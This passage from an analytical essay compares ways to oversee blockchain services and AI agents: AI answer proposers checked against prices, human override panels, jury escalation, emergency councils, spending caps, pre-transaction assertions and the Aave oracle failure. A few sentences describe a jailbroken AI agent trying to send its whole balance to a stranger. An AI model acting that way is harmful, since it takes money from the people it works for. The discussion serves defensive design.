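UMA has tried a similar division of labour on live Polymarket questions. Its first attempt at an AI proposer was only about 60 per cent accurate, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). The Optimistic Truth Bot, which UMA started in March 2025, splits the job into three parts.

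A router classifies the question as one about prices, sports or something else. It sends price and sports questions to a program that writes a short script and fetches the answer from a data provider, such as Binance for cryptocurrency prices. It sends open-ended questions to Perplexity, an AI search service, and deletes any sentence in the reply that lacks a source. If the classification is uncertain, the router uses both methods.

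An overseer then checks the answer for errors in format and evidence and compares it with the betting market. UMA (2025) explained in July that the overseer rejects an answer if the current price implies at least 85 per cent confidence in the opposite outcome. It sends the question back with a note on what went wrong. After four failed attempts, it marks the question "Too Early" and waits five minutes before trying again.

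The price veto gives the bot information from outside its own models, because traders may have seen something its searches missed. The veto would probably have blocked a proposal that the Dodgers had won, if traders who knew the score had already pushed the price close to zero. But traders can also be wrong as a group, and someone could delay a correct answer by pushing the price above 85 per cent.

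The bot's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question. UMA (2025) reported in June, after more than 3,000 markets, that the bot was about 78 per cent accurate overall and 99.3 per cent accurate on sports and asset prices. On whether a politician would say a particular word, it was 72 per cent accurate, even excluding cases that were too early to settle. Excluding both those cases and 50–50 results raised overall accuracy to 95 per cent. Much of the gap between the two overall figures arose because the bot often answered "Too Early" unnecessarily, which delays a payment but does not send it to the wrong person.

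UMA compared these figures with a "human benchmark" of 98.2 per cent, which is also the share of answers that went undisputed, not an accuracy rate. The test was easier than live use would be in one respect, because the bot started work only after a human had proposed an answer, which already suggested that the result was available.

In July 2025 the bot was still only shadowing human proposers, publishing its recommendations on X and putting no money at risk. UMA summed up its eventual aim as "AI proposes and humans decide", though humans would decide only the disputed cases. If the bot proposed answers on the blockchain with 95 per cent accuracy, one in twenty would be wrong. People had been disputing fewer than one in fifty answers, so they would have to object more often just to catch the bot's mistakes.

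### Freezing first and asking afterwards

A system can also pause a doubtful action until people have reviewed it. Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose this in *AgentCity* for an economy in which AI agents with different owners trade and work together. A monitoring program uses two separate scoring methods to compare each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If the program finds an anomaly, it freezes the task and refers the case to a human Override Panel, which can lift the freeze or penalise the agent's owner.

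The panel needs at least five members to decide, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Five is the smallest number that leaves an honest majority if two members are corrupt or mistaken. Nobody may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row, and members must stay out of cases that involve their own agents.

AgentCity also reserves human review for contested results. A program checks results that have one correct form, and several agents repeat high-value tasks so that the system can compare their answers.

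If no human responds, a frozen task in AgentCity stays frozen, whereas a proposed answer on UMA's oracle takes effect. Freezing is safer when the action would move money irreversibly, but each false alarm stops honest work until the panel meets. Freezing also doesn't prevent harmful behaviour that the monitoring program classifies as normal.

Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with 200 simulated agents, including some that cheat or vote as a bloc. A simulated adjudicator that follows fixed rules replaces the human panel, so the experiment can test whether cases reach the panel quickly, but not whether people would judge them well. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their design does not guarantee competent adjudicators.

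### Could a model judge the disputes?

If AI models could settle disputes as well as people do, there would be less reason to send disputes to people. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested this on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since reached a final result. They told five models to search the web for information available before UMA's decision and then apply Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and they used its most common answer.

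DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 232 markets, or 89.58 per cent. Qwen Max matched it in 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228, and a search version of GPT-4o in only 185. The answers were fairly stable. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96 per cent of the markets.

This is good evidence that a model can predict the outcome of a dispute, but weaker evidence that it can judge one correctly. Wen and colleagues used UMA's verdicts as the standard, so a model that repeated the token holders' mistakes would have scored well. Before a vote, the web may also contain traders' arguments and the current market price, which hint at the likely verdict. The study cannot show whether DeepSeek or UMA was right in the 27 markets where they differed.

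Even so, a model's opinion could be useful to the reviewers. A model can give one quickly, whereas a vote takes days, and disagreements between the model and the voters would show which verdicts should be checked again. The voters should not see the model's opinion until they have voted, or they might copy it.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from the wording of a market's rules. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would have been right half the time. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time and identified only about a third of the disputed markets. The researchers concluded that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, rather than from unclear rules.

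An exchange therefore has to sort its questions into easy and hard ones at settlement, when the evidence is available, rather than when it writes them. Sorting by subject would not solve the problem. Sports is among the subjects that software handles best, yet it made up 31.5 per cent of the disputed events that Wen and colleagues found, the largest share of any subject. This may partly reflect how many sports markets there are.

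### Who the reviewers are

On UMA's oracle, the reviewers are the token holders who have staked their tokens and choose to vote. During the secret phase of the vote, a voter publishes only a fingerprint that her computer calculates from her choice and a secret random number. Nobody can work out her choice from the fingerprint. In the reveal phase, she publishes the choice and the number, and the contract checks that they produce the same fingerprint, so she can't change her vote after seeing the others. Voters can still tell one another their intentions in the chat room beforehand.

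A voter who backs the losing outcome forfeits part of her stake, which is meant to make her take care. But the contract has no independent record of the right answer, so it counts a vote as wrong if it differs from the winning outcome. One disputed market, with over $200 million in trading, asked whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. A voter who thought his dark jacket and trousers were a suit, but expected most others to vote No, had a financial reason to vote No. When the evidence is clear, the most predictable answer is usually the true one, so the penalty encourages honest voting. The penalty helps least on ambiguous questions, which are the ones that escalation is supposed to send to people.

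Kleros, an arbitration service that also runs on Ethereum, uses small juries, usually of three people at first. People become eligible by staking its token, and the system draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who stake more. Jurors who vote for the final ruling earn fees, and those who vote against it lose some of their stake.

A party who dislikes the verdict can pay for an appeal, which brings in a new jury of twice the previous size plus one. Three jurors become seven, then fifteen, then thirty-one. The cost roughly doubles each time, so most small cases end early.

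Larger juries help only if jurors are usually right. If each juror independently has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the correct verdict, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of seven about 97 per cent. On a misleading case where each juror has only a 45 per cent chance, moving from three jurors to seven lowers the jury's chance from 43 to 39 per cent. As with Kota's three models, extra jurors add very little accuracy if they have all read the same inaccurate report.

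## The case for a small group that can stop the system

Juries, token votes and challenge windows can take longer than a theft. On November 3, 2025, an attacker drained $128.64 million in under 30 minutes from Balancer, a service where people trade tokens through shared pools, according to *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). UMA's token holders need about two days just to vote. Supporters of emergency councils therefore want a few named people to be able to pause a service or freeze stolen money at once, leaving everyone else to decide later what happens to the money.

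On this view the group only has to keep the money in place until a jury or a vote can judge, so it doesn't need better judgment than a jury. Since transfers are irreversible, a false alarm should usually do less harm than a missed theft. But if a lending service pauses while prices are falling, its borrowers can't add collateral, and when it reopens they may lose what they have already put up.

Opponents reply that a group with the power to stop a thief can also use it against anyone else. The group's keys exist even when there is no emergency, and someone may steal them, misuse them or pressure their holders.

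### The fork of 2016

Nobody could pause The DAO when an attacker exploited a flaw in its code in June 2016. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of The DAO's holdings, but The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks. Ethereum's developers and users spent those weeks arguing about a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that splits the chain if some participants refuse it. The fork went ahead in July and moved the ether to a contract from which members could reclaim their money. Some users objected that nobody should rewrite the ledger, and they kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

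Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, see the episode as evidence that even a supposedly unchangeable ledger depends on what its community will accept when the stakes are high. Luck also helped the slow procedure, because the thief had to wait too.

Many systems have since added emergency powers before they need them. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could have added the function with fairly small changes.

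### Who can stop what

Elem and Talmon sort emergency powers by scope, meaning how much of the system stops, and by authority, meaning who can stop it. They distinguish five levels of scope:

| Scope | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Everything on a blockchain | Validators halted BNB Chain in October 2022 during a $570 million theft |
| Asset | One or more tokens | The board of Gnosis Chain's bridge halted outflows of several major tokens in November 2025 |
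| Protocol | One service | Radiant Capital's council paused the lending service on three blockchains in October 2024 |
| Module | One function of a service | Rari paused borrowing of one token in April 2022 after an $80 million theft |
| Account | Particular addresses | Flow restricted 1,060 addresses in December 2025 after someone created counterfeit tokens |

Authority has three levels. At the first, a fixed set of key-holders can act, sometimes with a single signature. At the second, the community delegates limited powers to a council, often with a mandate and a duty to report. At the third, action requires a formal vote or broad agreement among users. Elem and Talmon compare these to oligarchy, representative democracy and direct democracy.

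A narrow freeze spares uninvolved users but requires better evidence and tools. Flow's restriction affected less than 0.01 per cent of its accounts, whereas the BNB Chain halt stopped every application on the network, including those unconnected to the theft.

The levels of authority are harder to tell apart. Elem and Talmon count the validators who halted BNB Chain as key-holders and the validators who froze accounts on Sui as a delegated body. They class VeChain's blocklist as a product of governance because the community authorised it by vote in December 2019, although validators enforce it. VeChain itself insisted on this distinction after the exchange Bybit, which ran the survey of 166 blockchains, listed it among chains with hidden freezing powers. These classifications affect any comparison of how well the three kinds of authority perform.

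### What an emergency power costs

Elem and Talmon also offer a formula for choosing among emergency arrangements:

expected cost = C + Σ p × (T × D + B)

C is the cost of centralisation, which users bear even if no emergency ever happens. The sum covers each type of attack. For each type, p is the chance that it happens, D is the money lost per minute, T is the number of minutes needed to contain it, and B is the one-off disruption caused by stopping the system.

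Suppose a lending service holds $50 million and faces a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that drains $200,000 a minute. A group of signers can stop it in 30 minutes, and a vote takes three days. Either way, the stoppage causes $1 million of disruption. Suppose also that the signers' standing power costs $1 million a year in lost trust, compared with $100,000 for the vote.

With signers, the attack takes $6 million, and the expected yearly cost is

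$1,000,000 + 0.05 × ($6,000,000 + $1,000,000) = $1,350,000.

For the vote, three days at $200,000 a minute would come to $864 million. The formula has no upper limit, but a service can't lose more than it holds, so the loss should be $50 million. The expected yearly cost is then

$100,000 + 0.05 × ($50,000,000 + $1,000,000) = $2,650,000.

The signers cost $1.3 million a year less than the vote. They would remain cheaper until their power cost $2.2 million a year more than the vote's.

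This result depends heavily on the speed of the attack. The next table keeps the other numbers and leaves out the standing costs:

| Speed of attack | Loss with signers | Loss with a vote | Yearly value of the signers' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one transaction | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $200,000 a minute | $6 million | $50 million | $2.2 million |
| $5,000 a minute | $150,000 | $21.6 million | $1.07 million |
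| $100 a minute | $3,000 | $432,000 | $21,450 |

Signers are most useful against attacks that last long enough for the signers to react but end before a vote could finish. They add nothing against an instant theft, which is over before they can act, and little against a slow leak, which leaves time for a vote.

Thieves may also steal the signers' keys. If stolen keys let a thief take the whole $50 million, a 2.6 per cent annual chance of theft would cancel the signers' $1.3 million advantage, unless the standing cost already included that risk. If the keys could only pause the service, a thief could cause perhaps $1 million of disruption, and the same chance of theft would cost an average of $26,000 a year. The power to pause is therefore much easier to justify than the power to move money or replace code.

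#### Can anyone measure the cost of centralisation?

Elem and Talmon estimate C by multiplying the total value of a system's tokens by the discount that investors apply because of the emergency power, and then by (1 − s), where s is the community's attitude to such powers, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (supportive). If the tokens are worth $100 million in total and the discount is 1 per cent, C is $1 million when opinion is neutral (s = 0), $800,000 when s is 0.2 and $1.2 million when s is −0.2.

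They estimated s by running 271 forum and Twitter posts through software that scores text as positive or negative, largely from its words. The average was +0.028, close to neutral. General posts about recovering stolen money scored +0.236, while those about emergency pauses scored −0.128, so people seem to like recovering the money more than the pause power that makes it possible.

Elem and Talmon consider this support for their formula, but the scores show only that opinions differ, not that a friendlier community leads investors to apply a smaller discount. The discount is still a guess, and Elem and Talmon acknowledge that quantities like C are best used as "structured thinking tools" rather than figures a designer could estimate with confidence. My $1 million could as easily have been $3 million, which would have reversed the result.

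### The record of 705 incidents

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They excluded 104 in which an emergency power could not have helped, including phishing and the collapse of the exchange FTX. Someone could in principle have intervened in the other 601, which involved $9.6 billion in losses, and people did so in 130. Elem and Talmon verified the timing, authority, scope and outcome of 52 of these interventions.

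| Who acted | Verified cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Most of the five votes did not have to stop a thief who could still move the money, so the table is weak evidence that slower responses work better. The DAO fork succeeded because the thief could not yet withdraw the ether. A hard fork of Gnosis Chain took about 30 days and recovered money that an earlier measure had already frozen. On Sui, validators froze the thief's accounts before the vote. The lending service MakerDAO was responding to a dollar token that lost its fixed value in March 2023, so there was no thief. The fifth case was VeChain's blocklist.

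Elem and Talmon say that the 87.8 per cent reflects recovery and legitimacy more than containment. It shows that a vote can return money that someone else has already secured, but it provides little evidence of what a vote could do during an attack.

The comparison between councils and key-holders is fairer but still weak. There are only nine council cases, so changing one from complete failure to complete success would raise the council average by 11 points, and the gap between the two groups is only 16 points. Councils and key-holders may also have faced different attacks. Elem and Talmon call delegated councils the "sweet spot". These numbers fit that view, but a few more cases could change that.

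Success appears to mean the share of the money saved, since Sui's score of 73 per cent is close to the $162 million frozen out of $220 million stolen. Typical results were poor. Half of the interventions that stopped a whole service or network scored 10 per cent or less, while the median for those aimed at accounts or single functions was 25.8 per cent. The narrower interventions were also slightly faster, at 90 minutes against 114, so there is no sign here that sparing bystanders makes a response less effective.

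The averages are higher than the medians, at 40.4 per cent for the broad interventions and 43.5 per cent for the narrow ones, because some interventions saved nearly everything. Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 per cent of the money lost, which strengthens the case for preparing for rare disasters even if emergency powers do little in a typical incident.

Elem (2026) reports in *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post about the same project, that the success rate rose from 10.9 per cent in 2024 to 82.5 per cent in 2025, and concludes that the industry is becoming more professional. That may be right, but if the rate is weighted by money, a few large rescues could explain much of the rise. None of these figures compares similar attacks with and without an emergency power, so they can't show how much the power itself saved.

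### Attacks that finish first

Some thefts take a single transaction. The attacker may use a flash loan, which lets anyone borrow a large sum without collateral as long as the same transaction repays it. The attacker borrows the money, distorts a price, takes the profit and repays the loan. The blockchain executes either the whole transaction or none of it, so a signer cannot intervene partway through.

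Elem and Talmon recommend the fastest possible responders for services exposed to flash loans. Only a rule that checks a transaction before it takes effect could save the money taken in the first transaction, but fast responders can still protect what the attacker has not yet reached. In May 2025 an attacker emptied one market on a service called Cork, and the team paused the remaining markets within about an hour.

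Other attacks leave more time to respond. One day in October 2024, thieves began taking money from Radiant Capital at 15:46 UTC, and its council had contained the theft on all affected blockchains by 17:40. Radiant lost about $50 million in those 114 minutes. Euler, a lending service with no immediate emergency control, lost $197 million in March 2023 and got money back only by negotiating with the attacker.

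The median times probably make every group look faster than it was, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert and leave out any time when theft was already under way. After the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, six days passed before anyone noticed.

Even on these figures, a typical group of key-holders needs about 30 minutes, which is as long as the entire attack on Balancer lasted.

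### Balancer's expired switches

The attacker exploited a rounding error in the code of some Balancer pools, repeating carefully chosen trades to turn tiny discrepancies into large profits. Estimates of the damage vary with what they include. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts it at more than $100 million across nine blockchains. Balancer's own report, which Elem and Talmon cite, lists $94.8 million stolen and $45.7 million recovered or protected.

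Balancer had two generations of the vulnerable pools, v5 and v6. Each pool had an emergency switch that worked only for a fixed period after launch, because the designers wanted users to know that eventually nobody would be able to interfere with their money. By November 2025 the period had expired for the v5 pools but not for the v6 pools.

Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls run by the security firm Hypernative had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every v6 pool that Balancer could still pause had stopped, but the v5 pools stayed open to the attacker. According to ForkLog, the developers said that v5 suffered the main damage and that the automatic pause saved v6 from heavy losses.

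This is close to a direct test of the argument, since the two groups of pools had the same flaw and the same attacker. The test isn't perfect, because the attacker may have chosen the v5 pools for their lack of a working pause switch or because they held more money. A working switch would probably have saved some of the money in v5, but not all of it, as the attacker had a head start of about 20 minutes. Software, rather than a meeting of signers, triggered the pause that worked.

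Other projects had copied Balancer's code. Bankless reported that Beets, a copy on the Sonic blockchain, lost $3.4 million and that about $12 million was exposed on Berachain. Berachain's validators halted the whole chain. Sonic froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours, but the attacker still moved 78.5 per cent of the funds out. The freeze blocked direct transfers from those accounts, but the attacker could still sign permissions that let an unfrozen address move the tokens.

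StakeWise, a service whose tokens the attacker had also taken, went further. Its seven-member emergency group destroyed the tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an address the DAO controlled, recovering $20.7 million. The team then asked members to vote on giving up this power.

### Freezing quickly and voting slowly

The strongest examples in favour of a small group are those in which it shares the work with a vote. In May 2025 a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Sui's validators, who run the network and process its transactions, refused any transactions sent from two of the thief's addresses. This trapped $162 million, but the other $58 million was already out of reach.

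Cetus then asked for a vote on changing the network's software to recover the trapped money. The voters were validators and others who had staked Sui's token, a much larger group than the one that had stopped the money from moving. They approved the change with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour, and the Sui Foundation abstained to remain neutral. The money went to an account that needed four of six signatures from Cetus, the foundation and a security firm.

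Arbitrum's Security Council followed a similar plan in April 2026. On April 18 attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens backed by staked ether. DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* (2026) reported that law enforcement gave the council information about the thief's identity. The council froze 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, worth $71.1 million, about 24 per cent of the amount stolen.

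Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 pm Eastern time on April 21. The correct date must be April 20, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am on April 21. The council therefore acted about two days after the theft. The freeze succeeded because the thief had not moved the ether, and a vote lasting weeks would have given the thief far longer to do so.

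Arbitrum had no built-in way to freeze an account, so the council temporarily replaced the code of the inbox, the contract through which messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum. The new version could send a message in someone else's name, and the council used it to transfer the ether as if the thief had ordered this. It then restored the original code. All three steps happened in a single transaction. Only a later decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

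KelpDAO had already used a simpler power by pausing its own contracts. Value the Markets' *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit* reports that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, credited the pause with helping to prevent a possible second theft of $95 million. If that is right, the pause protected more money than Arbitrum's more dramatic intervention.

### The objection to a standing power

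Most replies to the council's notice thanked it, but several people were uneasy about the power it had shown. One pointed out that nine of the twelve members can change the chain's core contracts immediately, and that nothing limits the method to stolen money. Another noted that Arbitrum had published no criteria for when the council may act this way, or who may ask it to. A third praised the council for staying "within a narrow scope". That describes this use of the power fairly well, but the council could use the same power on any account on the chain.

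Critics can object to the council's intervention without thinking it acted badly. Courts, governments and wealthy victims now know that the council can move people's money without their consent, and may demand that it do so again in a less clear case. Operators who can't intervene can honestly give that as their reason for refusing, but once they have intervened, they have to explain each refusal.

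Emergency powers also attract thieves. Thompson (2026) argues in *Bridge Admin Keys Are Becoming the Real Consensus Layer* that attacks in July 2026 on bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, exposed this danger. Control over validator keys, upgrades and emergency functions let attackers take millions without defeating the audited code. Radiant Capital's case is evidence both for and against such powers, because the thieves got in by compromising the hardware wallets of its keyholders, and a council with its own keys then stopped them.

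Someone may also trigger an emergency power out of malice. MakerDAO once had a module that could shut down the entire service and return users' collateral. Its successor, Sky, has retired the module. Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious triggering as one reason such powers are hard to maintain.

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Elem and Talmon draw a parallel with Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. They recommend that a council's mandate lapse unless members renew it. They would also let a pause switch expire only after the code has passed specific security tests, rather than on a fixed date as Balancer's did. Tying expiry to tests is sensible, but the v5 pools had run for years before anyone exploited the error, and no test can guarantee that no such flaws remain.

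Restricting what the group can do seems more promising. Liqwid, a lending service on the Cardano blockchain, lets one member of its core team halt activity within 5 to 15 minutes if its price data fails, while a larger group of signers has a separate power to pause. Curve, an exchange, lets its emergency group stop the issue of new tokens but not block deposits or withdrawals. Such rules limit the harm a dishonest member could do. They would also have prevented rescues like Arbitrum's, and a community has to accept that before it knows whose money will be at stake.

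### The elliptic-curve weakness of December 2026

Some emergencies involve no thief whose funds can be frozen. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026), the New York Times then reported that the weakness involved elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics that blockchains use for signatures and some proofs. The labs did not say which curves were affected.

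On December 6 the Ethereum Foundation warned people to treat one curve, BN254, as insecure. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that the foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service that relies on the curve, to withdraw their money, and said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Stone's account of the responses up to December 8 covers warnings and planned upgrades but mentions no chain that halted or froze accounts.

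The foundation could offer Tornado Cash's users little more than a warning, because the developers gave up control of the service's main pools in 2020 and nobody can now pause them or replace their code. Systems that keep these powers can repair faults centrally. ZK Nation's *Incident Report* describes a flaw in the program that checks the ZKsync network's proofs. ZKsync stopped new chains from connecting to one part of the network, installed a corrected program and let connections resume, and no funds were lost.

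An emergency council would be less help if ordinary signatures failed, because its members approve their actions on Ethereum with the same kind of keys that users have. Anyone who could forge a user's signature could also forge the council's. These keys are based on a curve called secp256k1, and nobody has publicly shown an attack on it.

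## The case for limits written into the code

Challengers, juries and emergency councils depend on someone noticing a problem and acting in time. Supporters of limits in code would rather make the harmful action impossible. They also argue that deception is less likely to get past a fixed limit than a reviewer. A jailbreak may cause an AI agent to try to send its whole balance to a stranger, but if the agent's account can pay only ten named suppliers, the payment will fail.

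The drawback is that people have to decide in advance what counts as harmful, and the code enforces the rule as written, even if they meant something else.

### Caps, rate limits and allowlists

Algithami notes that whoever holds a blockchain account's private key controls the account, so an agent with the key to an ordinary account can spend everything in it. Newer accounts are programmable, and their owners can set conditions on what the agent does. A cap limits the size of each payment, a rate limit restricts the total over a period, and an allowlist names the only addresses or contracts the agent may deal with. Chainlink's *SentinelCRE* describes a prototype that applies such limits to AI agents and requires two language models to approve each action.

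Suppose a DAO with $2 million lets an agent pay its suppliers, with a cap of $5,000 per payment. The cap alone offers little protection, since a hijacked agent could empty the treasury in 400 payments. If the DAO adds a rate limit of $20,000 a day, the most it can lose is

$20,000 × the number of days until someone stops the agent.

That is $20,000 if a member stops it within a day, but $600,000 if it takes a month. The DAO still needs people to monitor it, but they have more time to notice a problem.

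An allowlist can prevent the theft entirely if the thief controls none of the addresses on it. It is weaker if the list includes an exchange, because a hijacked agent could still trade there at a terrible price, possibly with the thief.

Attackers can also read public limits and stay just below them, so Dotcom's *Defensive Protocol Design* suggests adding a monitoring bot with private criteria. Users then have to trust a check they can't inspect. Even so, simple caps can save a lot of money. The lending service Abracadabra lost $1.8 million when an attacker exploited six of its retired contracts in October 2025, and Dotcom credits lending limits on those contracts with saving the service from ruin.

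### Timelocks

A timelock only delays a decision, giving people time to cancel it if it is bad or to withdraw their money before it takes effect. The delay is useless if nobody reads the decision before it ends.

Timelocks also delay repairs. The lending service Compound once had a bug that gave out too many of its COMP tokens. Dotcom recounts that Compound's developers started a fix, but the service's governance delay left them unable to stop more users from copying the exploit. By the time the fix took effect, users had drained $147 million, though some later returned their share.

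A designer can reduce this problem by letting people tighten a limit immediately but making them wait to loosen it. However, a tighter setting isn't always safer for everyone, as Aave's borrowers found in March 2026.

### Checks before a transaction runs

An assertion is a rule about what a transaction may do, which the network checks before the transaction takes effect. In January 2026 Linea, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum, added a system for checking assertions, the Credible Layer, built by the security firm Phylax Systems. *Credible Blocks*, an earlier description of the system by its developers, argues that a project needs to state only what must never happen, not how an attacker might cause it.

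Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* includes a sample rule requiring a contract's owner, the account with administrative powers, to be the same after a transaction as before it. Suppose Maria owns a contract that holds savings, and a thief has stolen her key.

1. The thief uses Maria's key to sign a transaction that would make him the owner.
2. Linea's sequencer, the software that puts transactions in order, passes it to the Credible Layer.
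3. The transaction calls the function that transfers ownership, which triggers the rule.
4. The Credible Layer simulates the transaction and compares the owner before (Maria) with the owner after (the thief).
5. The two differ, so the sequencer drops the transaction and Maria remains the owner.

The contract itself would have accepted the transfer, because the signature was genuine. The rule also works on contracts that nobody can modify and, unlike an emergency council, can stop a theft that takes a single transaction. However, the thief still has Maria's key and can use any of her powers that no rule covers.

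Developers can't put most attack-detection checks into an ordinary smart contract. Chen, Gorzny and Derka (2025), in *Instrumenting Transaction Trace Properties in Smart Contracts*, collected 188 programs that detect attacks and found that only 42 could run inside a contract, some of them at high cost. Checking at the network level seems fast enough. *Credible Blocks* reports a test in which 900 assertions added about 50 milliseconds to the time to build a block of 1,900 transactions.

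#### Are there really no false positives?

Elem and Talmon write that this design gives "zero false positives by construction". Phylax, quoted by Chen and colleagues, has made the same claim on the grounds that the system blocks only what a project has defined. Checking a transaction against an assertion gives a definite answer, while detecting unusual behaviour involves guesswork. If the software works properly, it never blocks a transaction that obeys the rule.

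But a rule can also block a transaction that the project wants. In Linea's tutorial, the reader tests the sample rule by trying to transfer ownership with the real owner's key, and the rule blocks the transfer. If Maria wanted to hand the contract to a colleague, she would consider that a false positive. *Credible Blocks* gives another example, a rule against upgrading a contract in the middle of the night. That might stop a thief, but it would also keep a developer from fixing a serious bug discovered at 3 am.

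*Designing Assertions*, a guide to writing rules for the Credible Layer, warns that unusual cases such as an empty fund are "common sources of false positives". For example, a fund might forbid any transaction that cuts the value of a share by more than 10 per cent. When the last investor withdraws, no shares remain, and a carelessly written rule might treat this as a fall in share value to zero and block her withdrawal.

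Rules can miss attacks too. The sample rule runs only when someone calls the usual function for transferring ownership, so it would miss a faulty upgrade that changed the owner in some other way.

An assertion also can't check whether the facts it relies on are true. Cindy, in *Lagoon*, describes rules for a service that invests in private loans. One rule, still in development, would check that a deposit raises the fund's recorded assets by exactly the right amount. But trusted managers decide what the loans are worth, and if they set the value too high, the rule will protect a wrong total.

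Experience with the Credible Layer is still limited. *Verify the security of your capital*, a page promoting the system, reports $16.3 million of deposits in protected contracts, compared with billions on the largest networks.

### Proofs that a program ran correctly

A validity proof is a short piece of data that shows a computation followed its program. On Linea, the operator runs a large batch of transactions and produces a proof, which a contract on Ethereum can check without repeating the work. If the check fails, the contract rejects the result. Unlike Arbitrum's fraud proofs, validity proofs don't need an honest challenger.

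The proof covers the network's own rules, which may not include a project's assertions. *Preemptive Provable Assertions* distinguishes rules that validity proofs enforce from promises that rest on an operator's deposit and reputation. The Credible Layer's checks on Linea appear closer to promises. If the sequencer skipped Maria's rule, the thief's transaction would still be valid under the ordinary rules, so the operator could presumably still prove that it had run correctly. Linea tells users they can trust it to enforce assertions if they already trust it to include their transactions.

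Proving that a large language model ran correctly is possible, but still slow and expensive. If an agent proved that it had run a particular model on a particular input, users would know that nobody had secretly substituted a cheaper model or altered the answer, but not whether the answer was right. The three models in Kota's test would still have been wrong about Glen Powell even with perfect proofs of what they computed. A jailbroken agent could also pass, because the jailbreak is part of the input and the model processed it as designed.

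### Aave's price ceiling

Aave, a large lending service, shows what happens when an automated program works within hard limits. Its borrowers put up collateral, and if the collateral becomes worth too little compared with the debt, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation. One popular form of collateral is wstETH, a token backed by staked ether whose exchange rate rises slowly as it earns rewards. An attacker who could inflate this rate could borrow against value that didn't exist, so Aave puts a ceiling on the rate it will accept:

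ceiling = stored rate + growth allowance × time since the stored date.

A program run by the risk firm Chaos Labs updated the stored rate and date. Chaos Labs acknowledges in its documentation that this requires "significant trust", which Aave reduces with range checks and minimum delays. According to *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, the proposal for the system, each program also receives only the permissions its task needs, and Aave's DAO can accept or reject the program's updates.

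The program made its first update to the wstETH ceiling on March 10, 2026, about two hours after its authorisation took effect. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains what went wrong. The program tried to raise the stored rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate a week earlier, but the contract limited increases to 3 per cent every three days, so the stored rate rose only to 1.1919. The limit did not apply to the date, which the program set to a week earlier as planned.

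| | Stored rate | Stored date | Resulting ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended update | 1.2282 | One week earlier | About 1.230 |
| Actual update | 1.1919 | One week earlier | 1.1939 |

The true rate that day was about 1.229. The intended ceiling would have been just above it and done no harm. But because of the 3 per cent limit, a safety measure, the update set a lower ceiling, which made Aave value wstETH about 2.85 per cent too low.

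LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report by another firm that advises Aave, counted 47 liquidations within two minutes, which cost borrowers about $1.03 million. All of them had enough collateral at the correct price. Chaos Labs reported that liquidators took 499 ether, worth almost the same amount at that day's price. LlamaRisk noticed the problem within minutes, but most or all of the damage was already done, and restoring the correct price took more than four hours.

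#### What the limits did and did not prevent

The program's narrow permissions prevented it from taking deposits, and the 3 per cent limit would have slowed an attacker trying to raise the ceiling. Chaos Labs stressed that Aave suffered no bad debt (loans that borrowers' collateral no longer covers). This is weak evidence that the limits worked because, as a member replied on Aave's forum, the accident had never created a risk of bad debt. The limits guarded mainly against pricing collateral too high, which endangers lenders, and did less to prevent pricing it too low, which hurts borrowers.

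LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) points out that a simple test of the update on a copy of the blockchain would have caught the error by showing the ceiling fall below the true rate. Chaos Labs promised to add such a test to its program but resisted a permanent safeguard that would pause liquidations after a suspicious fall, because the ceiling must be able to sit below the reported rate when an attacker has inflated that rate. A ceiling below the reported rate can therefore mean either that the system is working or that it has failed.

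Other rules have a similar problem. Elem and Talmon give the example of an assertion that a healthy account must not become open to liquidation in a single transaction. Applied to Aave's price updates, this would have blocked the mistake in March. It would also block accurate reports of a falling price, just when lenders most need liquidations.

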